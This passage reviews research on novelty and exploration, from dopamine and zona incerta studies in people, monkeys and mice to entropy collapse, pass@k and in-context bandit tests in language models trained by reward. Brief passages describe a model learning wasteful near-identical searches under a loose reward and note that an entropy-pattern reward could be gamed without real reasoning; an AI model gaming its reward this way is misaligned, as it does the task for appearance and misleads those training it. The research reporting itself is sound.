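The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, with separate starting values for new and familiar photographs. The best-fitting values averaged £0.41 for new photographs and £0.37 for familiar ones, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. The difference was statistically reliable across the group but varied widely between people. One participant's starting value for new photographs was 17% below their value for familiar ones, and another's was 53% above.

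A high starting value lowers the prediction error when the result appears. If a new photograph pays nothing, the error is −0.41 instead of −0.37, and if it pays £1, the error is 0.59 instead of 0.63. The bonus therefore fades as the person tries the photograph, as other optimistic starting values do.

Wittmann and colleagues calculated each person's prediction errors with and without a novelty bonus. The difference between the two correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. Activity in an overlapping area correlated with the ordinary prediction error. People whose choices showed a larger novelty bonus also had stronger bonus-related activity in the right ventral striatum and the midbrain.

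The response to choosing a new photograph rose and then dipped, and dopamine neurons show a similar pattern when animals see new things in tasks without reward. This pattern fits a high starting value, because higher expectations lead to greater disappointment, but also a shaping bonus. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. The researchers also point out that another brain area might have caused the preference for new photographs, and that the striatal activity might reflect the resulting choices.

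They suggest that people use novelty as a substitute for uncertainty, which is harder to calculate. This usually works in nature because animals tend to know little about unfamiliar things. It fails when a manufacturer sells an old product in new packaging, and it failed in this experiment for the same reason. In an earlier gambling experiment, where the payoffs drifted but the options always looked familiar, the group had found no sign that people favoured uncertain options.

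### Dopamine as part of an estimate of uncertainty

Novelty might instead help the brain estimate its own uncertainty. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in the striatum, where one pathway promotes an action and the other holds it back.

In their model, the promoting connection, G, grows mostly after results that are better than expected. The restraining connection, N, grows mostly after results that are worse. Half the difference between them, Q, estimates the action's average reward. Half their sum, S, estimates how much the reward varies. Dopamine strengthens the promoting pathway and weakens the restraining one, so the action's score, apart from random noise, is

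T = Q + λDS

where D is the dopamine level and λ is the strength of its effect. If G is 7 and N is 3, then Q is 2 and S is 5. Without dopamine the action scores 2, but if λD is 0.2 it scores 3.

Suppose that the dopamine response to an option falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the animal has tried it. The bonus is then proportional to S/√n, where S is how far the option's rewards typically differ from their average. S/√n is a standard measure of uncertainty about an average. If S is 4, this measure is 2 after four tries and 1 after sixteen. If S is 1, it is 0.5 after four tries. After four tries each, the bonus is therefore four times as large for the more variable option, whereas a bonus based on novelty alone would be the same for both.

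Wang and colleagues compared this idea with recordings of 58 dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning how often new pictures led to juice. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the neurons' response didn't depend on the chance of juice, but it weakened as the picture became familiar. Their activity from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds came to reflect the chance of juice. The early signal might therefore guide the choice, while the later one guides learning.

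The early response fell faster than the ideal rate, roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.79, where n is the number of presentations, and settled above zero. After sixteen presentations, the part that fades would be at 11% of its first level, compared with 25% at the ideal rate. Because the response never reaches zero, an animal that used it would always keep some preference for variable options, even familiar ones. In simulated bandit tasks, the faster decline made little difference to performance. The model also fitted people's choices between two options about as well as a more idealised model, or better, depending on which of two statistical criteria was used.

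These results show that the mechanism could work, but they don't show that the brain uses it. The dopamine signal would have to represent the novelty of each option separately, and nobody has established that it can. The timing is also an open question, because monkeys in a related choice task moved their eyes about 0.6 seconds after the options appeared, well after the early response. Wang and colleagues propose a direct test: triggering a brief release of dopamine within 0.2 seconds of showing the options. If they are right, the animal should explore more on that same choice, before it can learn anything.

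### What happens when a drug blocks dopamine or noradrenaline

If dopamine responses make people choose new options, a drug that interferes with dopamine might reduce those choices. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) gave 60 people one of two drugs or a placebo, without the participants or experimenters knowing who had received which. One drug was 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks the D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. The other was 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks some receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal.

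Participants picked apples from three trees on a screen and tried to get large ones. Before choosing, they saw sample apples from some of the trees. One tree might have three samples and another only one, while a "novel" tree had none. Sometimes there was also a tree whose single sample suggested its apples were small. In some rounds participants could pick once, and in others six times.

People chose the novel tree more often when they had six picks, as expected if they explored to use what they learned. Neither drug had a detectable effect on how often they chose it, or on the novelty bonus in the model that best fitted their choices. But people who took propranolol chose the tree with small apples less often and were more likely to repeat their choice when the same set of trees appeared again. This suggests that noradrenaline contributes to random exploration that ignores what a person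 knows, like the random choices of an ε-greedy learner.

Amisulpride's lack of effect is only weak evidence against a dopamine bonus, because the groups were small and the drug did not block D1 receptors, which matter for the promoting pathway in Wang and colleagues' model. In addition, the tree was new in the sense that participants had no information about its apples, whereas Wittmann and colleagues' photographs were new because people had never seen them.

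Experimenters have also increased dopamine activity. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* (Koster, Seow and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which monkeys chose new options over familiar ones more often when given a drug that blocks the removal of dopamine after its release. This is better evidence than a brain scan that dopamine influences these choices, but more dopamine throughout the brain could affect choice in several ways.

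Koster and colleagues' experiment suggests that novelty speeds up movement. They showed people pictures of vehicles, and people had to either press a button or hold back when a circle appeared, depending on the type of vehicle. People responded in about 575 milliseconds after a picture they had never seen and 589 after a familiar one, although familiar pictures should have been easier to recognise. The benefit was greatest when the circle appeared soon after the picture. Pressing faster didn't bring a reward on any trial, though participants knew that their overall performance would affect their pay. The experimenters didn't measure dopamine, but they suggest that its release helped people to act sooner. If so, some of the dopamine response to novelty may prepare an animal to act without making the new thing seem more valuable.

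### When a new thing may be a threat

A dopamine response to something new can also accompany avoidance of it. In mice, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that new cues caused dopamine activity in the tail, or rear, of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, where Wittmann and colleagues found their bonus, dopamine responded to cues only after the mice had learned to associate them with a reward. This difference may be because people in Wittmann and colleagues' task knew that any photograph might bring a reward, so they could expect one from a new photograph.

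Dopamine in the tail of the striatum seems to promote caution. Mice usually explore a new object in bouts of approach and retreat. *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* cites evidence that mice stop avoiding new things and possible threats after experimenters destroy the dopamine neurons that connect to this area. A researcher who measured dopamine without checking where in the brain it was released could therefore mistake wariness for curiosity.

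Novelty also affects how animals learn about unpleasant events. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* found that novelty raised dopamine release while mice learned that a cue predicted something unpleasant, and could change whether dopamine rose or fell in response to the cue. A novelty bonus that always adds to expected reward would not by itself explain this change.

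Animals also differ in how they weigh the possible benefits of novelty against its dangers. In one experiment, mice differed markedly in how they approached an unfamiliar object placed near a corner of a familiar arena. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models these differences by treating the object as a possible source of both reward and harm. A mouse might hesitate because it thinks danger is likely, or because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The same calculation could therefore produce either curiosity or neophobia, depending on the animal's beliefs or its attitude to risk.

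### Circuits outside the dopamine system

Dopamine can't account for all interest in new things. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues note that unexpected rewards tend to activate all midbrain dopamine neurons, while new stimuli activate only some of them. In one experiment, mice turned their attention to rare smells even though the smells didn't activate their dopamine neurons.

Some of the strongest causal evidence concerns the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus that connects to areas controlling eye and body movements. Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice need certain inhibitory neurons there to decide to investigate an object or another mouse. When the experimenters made these neurons more active, the mice investigated more thoroughly.

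Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues reported similar results in monkeys in 2022. The monkeys could look at familiar objects, some of which made a new object appear but brought no extra reward. Many neurons in the zona incerta became more active before the monkeys looked at an object that predicted something new. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the region, the monkeys sought new objects less. A part of the temporal lobe involved in recognising objects supplied much of the information about coming novelty. Many of the dopamine neurons recorded did not appear to control this behaviour.

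The monkeys looked at a familiar object in order to see a new one, so their novelty seeking is more than a reflex towards whatever has just appeared. A reinforcement learner could behave the same way by assigning some of the new object's value to the familiar object that leads to it. But the brain may process novelty partly outside the system that processes food and juice rewards, which would let an animal's interest in new things change without changing how much it wants food.

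Noradrenaline neurons in the brainstem also respond to new things within about 150 milliseconds, and their response fades quickly with repetition. In a new environment, these neurons release dopamine as well, which improves memory. So a rise in dopamine in a new place doesn't have to come from the midbrain neurons that signal reward prediction errors.

### Novelty and uncertainty in human choice

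In most experiments on exploration, the newest option is also the one people know least about. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) separated novelty from uncertainty in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation* by changing what familiar options paid. Their 32 participants visited 20 imaginary casinos while in a brain scanner. Each casino had five slot machines, three from earlier casinos and two new.

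The researchers reset the machines' payoffs in every casino, so what people had learned about a machine elsewhere didn't help them. This made a familiar machine as uncertain as a new one. On each trial, people chose between two machines, which could differ in how new they looked or how often they had been tried in the current casino. A visit lasted about 20 trials. Each win was worth a dollar, but the researchers paid out for only one randomly chosen casino.

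In one task, people tended to prefer novelty but avoid uncertainty. When two machines had about the same expected reward, people tended to choose the new one over the familiar one. When both machines were familiar, people tended to avoid the one they knew less about. A second experiment with 79 people reproduced these effects.

The preferences for uncertainty and novelty also changed differently as the end of a visit approached. Early on, some people sought out uncertain machines and others avoided them, with no clear preference on average. Later, people became more reluctant to try uncertain machines, which makes sense because they had fewer chances left to use what they learned. New machines became more attractive over the same period, even though learning about them was becoming less useful.

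Cockburn and colleagues explain the attraction to new machines by giving them a high starting value, much like the one Wittmann and colleagues proposed. A person who expects more money from a new machine will choose it no matter how many trials remain. But a bonus for uncertainty is recalculated at each choice, so it can shrink or become a penalty as the end approaches. This alone doesn't explain why people didn't start avoiding new machines, which were also uncertain. The researchers therefore added a second effect of novelty to their model, which makes people pay less attention to uncertainty. They report that both the choices and the brain activity support this.

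This may also explain why Dubois and colleagues found that people chose the novel tree more when they had more picks. Choosing that tree gave people information they could use later, so its appeal should depend on how many picks remained. People couldn't tell what a machine paid from its unfamiliar appearance, but they were still more likely to choose a machine that looked unfamiliar. The comparison is tentative because the tasks differed in other ways, but it suggests that experiments on "novelty" can measure either the appeal of useful information or the appeal of unfamiliarity itself.

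### Exploring a world with a random part

Bandit tasks can't show whether people will make a long detour to see something new. In 2025, Modirshanechi and colleagues reported an experiment in which people moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs below each image. Participants had to reach a goal image five times, starting again near the beginning after each success. They didn't know how many images there were or how the network connected them.

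| Images | Number | Where the three discs led |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the goals | 6 | One step forward, to a trap, or back to the same image; on the fourth image, the last of these led to the random part instead |
| Traps | 2 | Two discs led to a trap again and one to the start of the path |
| Random part | 50 | Two discs led to another random image and one back to the fourth image on the path |
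| Goals | 3 | Ended the episode |

The random part works like a noisy television that the viewer can operate, because each click brings up an unpredictable image. The researchers made everyone's first choice at the fourth image lead there, so all participants knew about it.

Participants also knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The path almost always led to the same goal, with a chance of about one in 100 million of reaching either of the others. The value of this goal varied at random between participants. The researchers excluded six of the 63 participants. Of the remaining 57, the goal was worth 2 francs for 21, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. After finding it, participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had a good reason to look for a better one, while those whose goal was worth 4 francs had no reason to.

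In the first episode, before anyone had received a reward, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more of their time in the random part. In episodes 2 to 5, people with a lower reward took longer to return to the goal and spent a larger share of their time in the random part. The search therefore depended on whether people could hope for more money, although some who already had the 4-franc goal still went to the random part.

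The people with 2 francs searched for about as long in each episode. The data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one, which is moderate evidence that the search didn't decline. Looking for a better goal was reasonable at first, since participants couldn't know that the others were practically out of reach. But the possible gain fell as the experiment went on. At the start of episode 2, someone who found the 4-franc goal and returned to it each time would have earned 8 francs more in total. By episode 5, the most they could gain was 2 francs. Participants also had more evidence by then that the random part didn't contain a goal.

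Poor memory of the route doesn't seem to explain the detours. After the experiment, participants drew the connections between a selection of the images. Each link on the way from the traps to the last image before the goal appeared in at least 75% of the drawings, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole route correctly. Some even linked the fourth image to a random one, though they had never gone directly from one to the other.

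### Which intrinsic reward fits people's choices

To find out what drew people to the random part, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four learning models. Each had a set of Q-values for money, and three also had a set for an intrinsic reward, which was either novelty, surprise or information gain. In simplified form, the probability of choosing action a in state s was proportional to

exp[β_ext Q_ext(s,a) + β_int Q_int(s,a)]

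β_ext and β_int set how strongly extrinsic and intrinsic value affect the choice. The fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of monetary reward were high.

The three intrinsic rewards differ in the random part. As in the random room that Gruaz and colleagues simulated, information gain there fades with experience, while surprise stays high, at about 5.6 bits per click. Novelty depends on how the learner has spent its time. Suppose someone has made 400 moves, 100 of them in the random part, and has seen each image there about twice. Each of those images then has a novelty of about 7.6 bits, compared with only 3 bits for an image on the path that they have seen 50 times. If they stayed in the random part for long enough, its images would become less novel and images elsewhere would become more novel. A novelty-seeker therefore keeps visiting the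 random part but has much more reason to leave it than a surprise-seeker does.

The researchers fitted the models to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the choices of the rest. The novelty-seeking model was best for most people, with information gain second. Novelty-seeking was also best for more people than any other model in each of the three reward groups. Simulated novelty-seekers came closest to the participants on 43 summary measures, such as time spent in the random part. The novelty-seeking model predicted just over 40% of choices correctly in the first episode and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance.

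The group's earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise*, also favoured novelty, but in a world without randomness, where seeking novelty helps a learner find the goal. The later result is more informative because seeking novelty could lead people away from the goal. The later result also goes against the common belief that humans don't have the noisy-TV problem. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants, unlike someone watching ordinary static, chose when to change the image, as a viewer does when switching channels or scrolling through short videos.

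The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters and the one without had 19. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as ways of summarising thousands of choices, not as full theories of the mind, and say they can't be confident that the novelty model reflects the true process. A different model might fit better. The researchers also let β_ext and β_int differ between the reward groups, so every model already allowed for the possibility that people explore more when their reward is low. The fit supports the idea that novelty guided the search, but it doesn't explain how people decided how much to search.

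The participants were volunteers, with an average age of 24, who answered advertisements on one university's website, and they did only one task. Four of the six people excluded from the study had taken more than three times as many actions as their group's average, and three of those four had the 4-franc goal. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but if these people were keen explorers, the study understates how much people explored when they had nothing to gain. Participants lost only time by taking a detour, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still visit the random part if every click cost them money.

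## Exploration in language models trained by reward

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems by reward also has to explore. It writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the probabilities are the policy. Because the model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, its policy is far better than random before it receives its first reward.

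### Learning from checkable answers

Developers improve this policy through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in right solutions more probable and those in wrong solutions less probable.

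A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution with the rest of its group. A solution with reward r gets an advantage of

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to the solution's advantage, A, including tokens that did not affect the result. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73.

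The model explores only through its own samples. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *R3*, the same happens when all eight are right. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two thirds of its groups, and a model that solves it 0.1% of the time will fail all eight in more than 99% of them. GRPO has no bonus for unusual attempts, so the model finds a new kind of solution only if its existing policy produces one.

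### Policy entropy in a training run

Researchers track how varied the samples are by measuring policy entropy. At one point in a solution it is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. They then average H over the points in many solutions. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 93-to-7 split about 0.25 and a 99.9-to-0.1 split about 0.008.

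In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) logged the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, during GRPO training. Entropy began at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero, leaving the model almost deterministic. Over the same training, the model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 21.2% to 45.5%.

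A model with so little variety may have nothing left to learn from. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the same model for 5,000 steps with an improved form of GRPO. Entropy approached zero by step 1,000. Accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, peaked at about the same time and then levelled off.

### Why entropy falls

Reinforcing a token raises its probability and lowers that of the others, so the effect on entropy depends on how probable the token already was. Luo and colleagues work out this effect for small updates.

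| | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Solution was right, so training strengthens the token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Solution was wrong, so training weakens the token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcing likely tokens need not narrow the policy, even though they turn up most often in the samples. Rare large increases in entropy offset frequent small decreases, as they did for the policy-gradient learner with two equally good options. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, strengthening the likely one lowers entropy by about 0.04 per unit of step size, while strengthening the unlikely one raises it by about 0.36 but happens one ninth as often. Luo and colleagues prove that these effects cancel for any set of probabilities if reward doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so a steady fall in entropy must have another cause.

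That cause is that likely tokens also tend to earn more reward. Cui and colleagues (2025) expressed this as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Here Δz is the change that training makes to a token's score, the number from which the model computes the token's probability. If the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the two-token example, suppose the likely token has an average advantage of 0.1 and the unlikely one −0.9. The advantages average zero over the samples, but entropy still falls. With the signs reversed, the unlikely token is the better one and entropy rises at first.

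A model trained on so much writing usually gives better continuations higher probability, so the covariance is mostly positive. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller Qwen model consistently gave its correct solutions higher probability than its incorrect ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the covariance formula on 44 changes between successive saved versions of its models. The formula correctly predicted the direction of 42 changes, with a median error of 12.7% in their size.

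Cui and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to a small share of tokens with large covariances. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found that a few large updates account for much of the total effect. Updates that raised entropy were often on connecting words such as "and" or "first", after which a solution can continue in many ways. Updates that lowered it were often on words such as "find" and "final", in more formulaic passages.

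The fall in entropy also reinforces itself, because as unlikely tokens become rarer, the model samples fewer of the ones that could raise entropy again. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues consider collapse easier to trigger than to reverse. When they kept only the updates that raise entropy, the model stayed varied but learned poorly. Keeping only the updates that lower entropy made reward rise quickly at first, but the model soon lost the variety it needed for later progress.

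### The chance of success in many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether a model has lost variety. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, the probability that a single sample is correct, so they estimate pass@k from n samples. They count the correct samples, then calculate the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. If two of ten samples are correct, the estimated pass@3 is about 0.53.

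Suppose that before training a model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.05. Training raises the first to 0.90 and lowers the second to 0. The averages over the two problems are:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.175 | 0.529 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. With five or more attempts, the original is better, which matters if a program can check every attempt and keep the right one. It also matters for further training, because about a third of the original model's groups of eight attempts at the second problem would have contained a success to learn from, and none of the trained model's would.

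A real model's chance of writing a given solution is rarely exactly zero. If the second probability fell to 0.0001 instead, pass@100 on that problem would be about 1%, but pass@100,000 would be over 99%. So a low pass@k shows that a solution has become hard to find, not that the model can't produce it.

A high pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because the checker grades only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed among them at random would have a pass@1,000 of about 63%.

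### New abilities or concentrated ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities. They concluded that it mostly makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. As in the worked case, training could even reduce the number of problems a model solved when given many attempts.

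Studies of longer training disagree. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for an unusually long time, penalizing it for drifting from a reference policy that the researchers periodically reset. Jiang and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can uncover reasoning the original model lacked.

Both findings could be correct, because longer training gives a model more chances to build on rare successes. Suppose a solution needs three steps, each of which the original model gets right 1% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so even pass@1,000 will be close to zero. If training on easier problems teaches the model to get each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the hard problem about 73% of the time. Researchers could disagree about whether this is a new ability or only an improvement at steps the model already knew, partly because they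 differ on how rare a success must be before it counts as absent.

In a recent test, Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with about three and seven billion parameters, on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five alternatives. The table gives results for the larger model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For the single-attempt results, the model always chose its most probable token.

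| Training method | Single attempt | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% |

With the larger model, every method roughly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but none raised pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. With the smaller model, four of the six methods raised pass@64 slightly, by at most 0.8 points, or four problems. These results support Yue and colleagues, at least for short training. But the original models already had a pass@64 above 92%, so the test left little room to detect a new ability. Each model also went through its training problems only once, with a single random seed.

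Yu and colleagues then checked whether the models still solved problems in different ways. They grouped correct solutions by their main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the choice among strategies. A model that uses two strategies equally often has an effective number of 2, which falls to about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time. Every trained model that they could assess had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original number. Models that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64, but this link is tentative because there were only five or six models of each size.

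Training designed to preserve entropy can reduce the loss. In Luo and colleagues' 5,000-step run, a model with steadier entropy had a higher pass@32 than the GRPO model throughout. But both models had been trained, so comparing them can't show whether either could solve problems that the original model couldn't.

### Why total entropy can mislead

Losing entropy isn't always a loss of useful exploration, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Yu and colleagues make this precise. If the model is right with probability p, the entropy of its complete solutions is

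H(total) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(right solutions) + (1 − p) × H(wrong solutions)

Suppose a model is right half the time. Its correct answers are spread evenly over four solutions and its wrong answers evenly over 64. Its total entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 bits. If training raises its accuracy to 90% and changes nothing else, the total falls to about 2.87 bits, although the model still uses all four correct solutions.

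A different model might be right 60% of the time, always with the same solution, and otherwise choose equally among 27 bad ones. Its total entropy is also about 2.87 bits, so that number alone doesn't show that this model, unlike the first, has lost all variety in its correct solutions.

Token entropy follows a similar pattern in real models. In all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared, entropy was higher in wrong solutions than in right ones. The difference remained when they looked only at problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models. Some of the fall in average entropy during training could therefore come simply from having fewer wrong solutions.

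Very low entropy may be a warning sign. The GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training. On a single attempt, the larger model did about as well with GTPO as with GRPO, but GTPO gave the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, a version of GRPO with collapsed entropy had a pass@32 of 41.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 33.6% for a model that received an entropy bonus. These figures need some caution, because elsewhere in the paper the bonus model's pass@k falls as k rises, which is impossible.

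### Ways to keep exploration going

Adding entropy to the reward is the obvious remedy, and engineers have long used it with other learners, but it makes a language model less certain everywhere, even where only one token makes sense. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, entropy began to grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps, and the solutions became longer and less focused.

Other methods change a limit in GRPO called clipping. Training often makes several updates from one batch of solutions, and clipping stops an update from strengthening a token further once its probability has risen by 20%. A token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.8 can reach 0.96. A variant called clip-higher raises the limit to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain slightly more probability. Xu and colleagues found that the tokens held back by the upper limit tended to be ones that would have raised entropy.

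Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the few tokens with the largest covariances. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. Xu and colleagues' method adjusts the updates for all tokens. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthens the updates that raise it and weakens those that lower it until the two effects balance. If the updates in a batch would raise entropy by 1 and lower it by 3, the method multiplies the first group by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so the increase and the decrease are both 1.5.

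They tested all of these on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% |
| Balanced updates | 52.4% |

The balanced method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.9 points, but it also made only one update per batch. GRPO with one update per batch gained 4.6 points without balancing, though its entropy still collapsed, so balancing accounts for about 2.3 of the 6.9 points. For each model, Xu and colleagues reported the saved version that scored best on these same benchmarks, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

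Luo and colleagues found that a very small adjustment can be enough to keep entropy from collapsing. In correct solutions, their method multiplies the advantage of the least likely 10% of tokens by 1.1, but only while entropy is below 0.3. Even a factor of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, as one would expect if the opposing effects nearly cancel. With their method, entropy stayed near 0.3 and the model continued to improve up to step 5,000. Its average accuracy was 54.4%, against 49.1% for their improved GRPO, and models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 5.9 and 4.6 points. Without the upper limit on entropy, the adjustment made the model explore too much and learn less.

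Li and colleagues control entropy by discarding solutions. The model learns only from its wrong solutions when entropy is below a target range, and only from its correct ones when entropy is above it. A fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, because the model made so few mistakes that it had little to learn from when entropy needed to rise. A target that fell steadily worked best, which resembles the shift from wide to narrow search in Gopnik's account of childhood.

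With the falling target, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 13.1% after 100,000 samples to 16.2% after 400,000, while with GRPO it fell from 9.9% to 9.4%. Clip-higher reached 13.6% and Clip-Cov 15.0%, so simpler methods achieved much of the gain. Li and colleagues also claim a 50% improvement in pass@32 on this test, but their main table appears to give 46.7% against 40.0%, or 14 problems against 12.

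Small tests are a weakness of the whole literature. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook on training models with little computing power, Verma (2026) calculates that a score near 50% on 36 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points. When he retested one of his own models on 500 questions per subject instead of about 36, two of its best scores fell by 7 and 11 points. The AIME has only 30 problems a year. Researchers often average 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems.

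Researchers have also tried rewarding unusual solutions, much as engineers reward rarely visited states in games. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos gave bonuses for final answers that the model had seldom produced, or penalised repeated answers within a batch. They reported better accuracy with less loss of variety. Final answers are easier to count than whole solutions, which almost never repeat word for word. But a bonus for rare answers is the same for two strategies that lead to the same answer, and it can also reward wrong answers that are rare.

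Jiang and colleagues reward solutions that ran out of space before reaching an answer. They rank these solutions by entropy, favouring those with high entropy at a few tokens and low entropy overall. Their theory is that good reasoning considers alternatives at a few important points and is otherwise steady. The reward doesn't depend on whether the alternatives were good, so a model might learn to produce this entropy pattern without reasoning well.

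Some training methods also store past solutions. If every new attempt at a problem fails, they add an earlier success to the group so that the model can learn from the difference in reward. Like the archive in *Go-Explore*, this preserves rare discoveries, but the model must first solve the problem at least once.

### Exploring within a task

A model may also need to explore after training, while it works on a single task. Policy entropy is a poor measure of this ability. The upper-confidence rule has entropy close to zero, because it always makes the same choice after the same results, apart from ties, yet it keeps returning to options it has rarely tried. A language model could likewise write almost the same thing every time in a given situation and still explore well, if what it writes depends sensibly on what it has already tried.

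Language models mostly explored poorly in early tests with bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues described the options to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in words and let them choose repeatedly. Most combinations of model and instructions failed. Often the model settled on an option early and never returned to the best one, as a greedy learner would. GPT-4 explored reliably only when the researchers told it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each option's results. Since GPT-4 didn't have to tally the results itself when given the summary, some of the other failures may have come from poor record-keeping rather than a weak tendency to explore.

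A year later, Schmied and colleagues reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) that models in Google's Gemma 2 family could often describe a good strategy but chose whichever option had given the most reward so far. Training them by reward on such tasks made them explore more. This agrees with Rentschler and Roberts's argument that a learner can come to explore without a bonus for exploring. Training by reward can therefore reduce the variety of a model's solutions to a mathematics problem and increase exploration in another kind of task. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

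A model can do more without exploring better. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. When he rewarded it only for correct answers, with no penalty for wasted searches, it made many nearly identical searches and its answers didn't improve.

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test of exploration within a task. An agent plays an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. Humans can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July.

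GPT-6 Astra has two scores from 3 September because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the information the model receives. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working text. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the better measure of progress.

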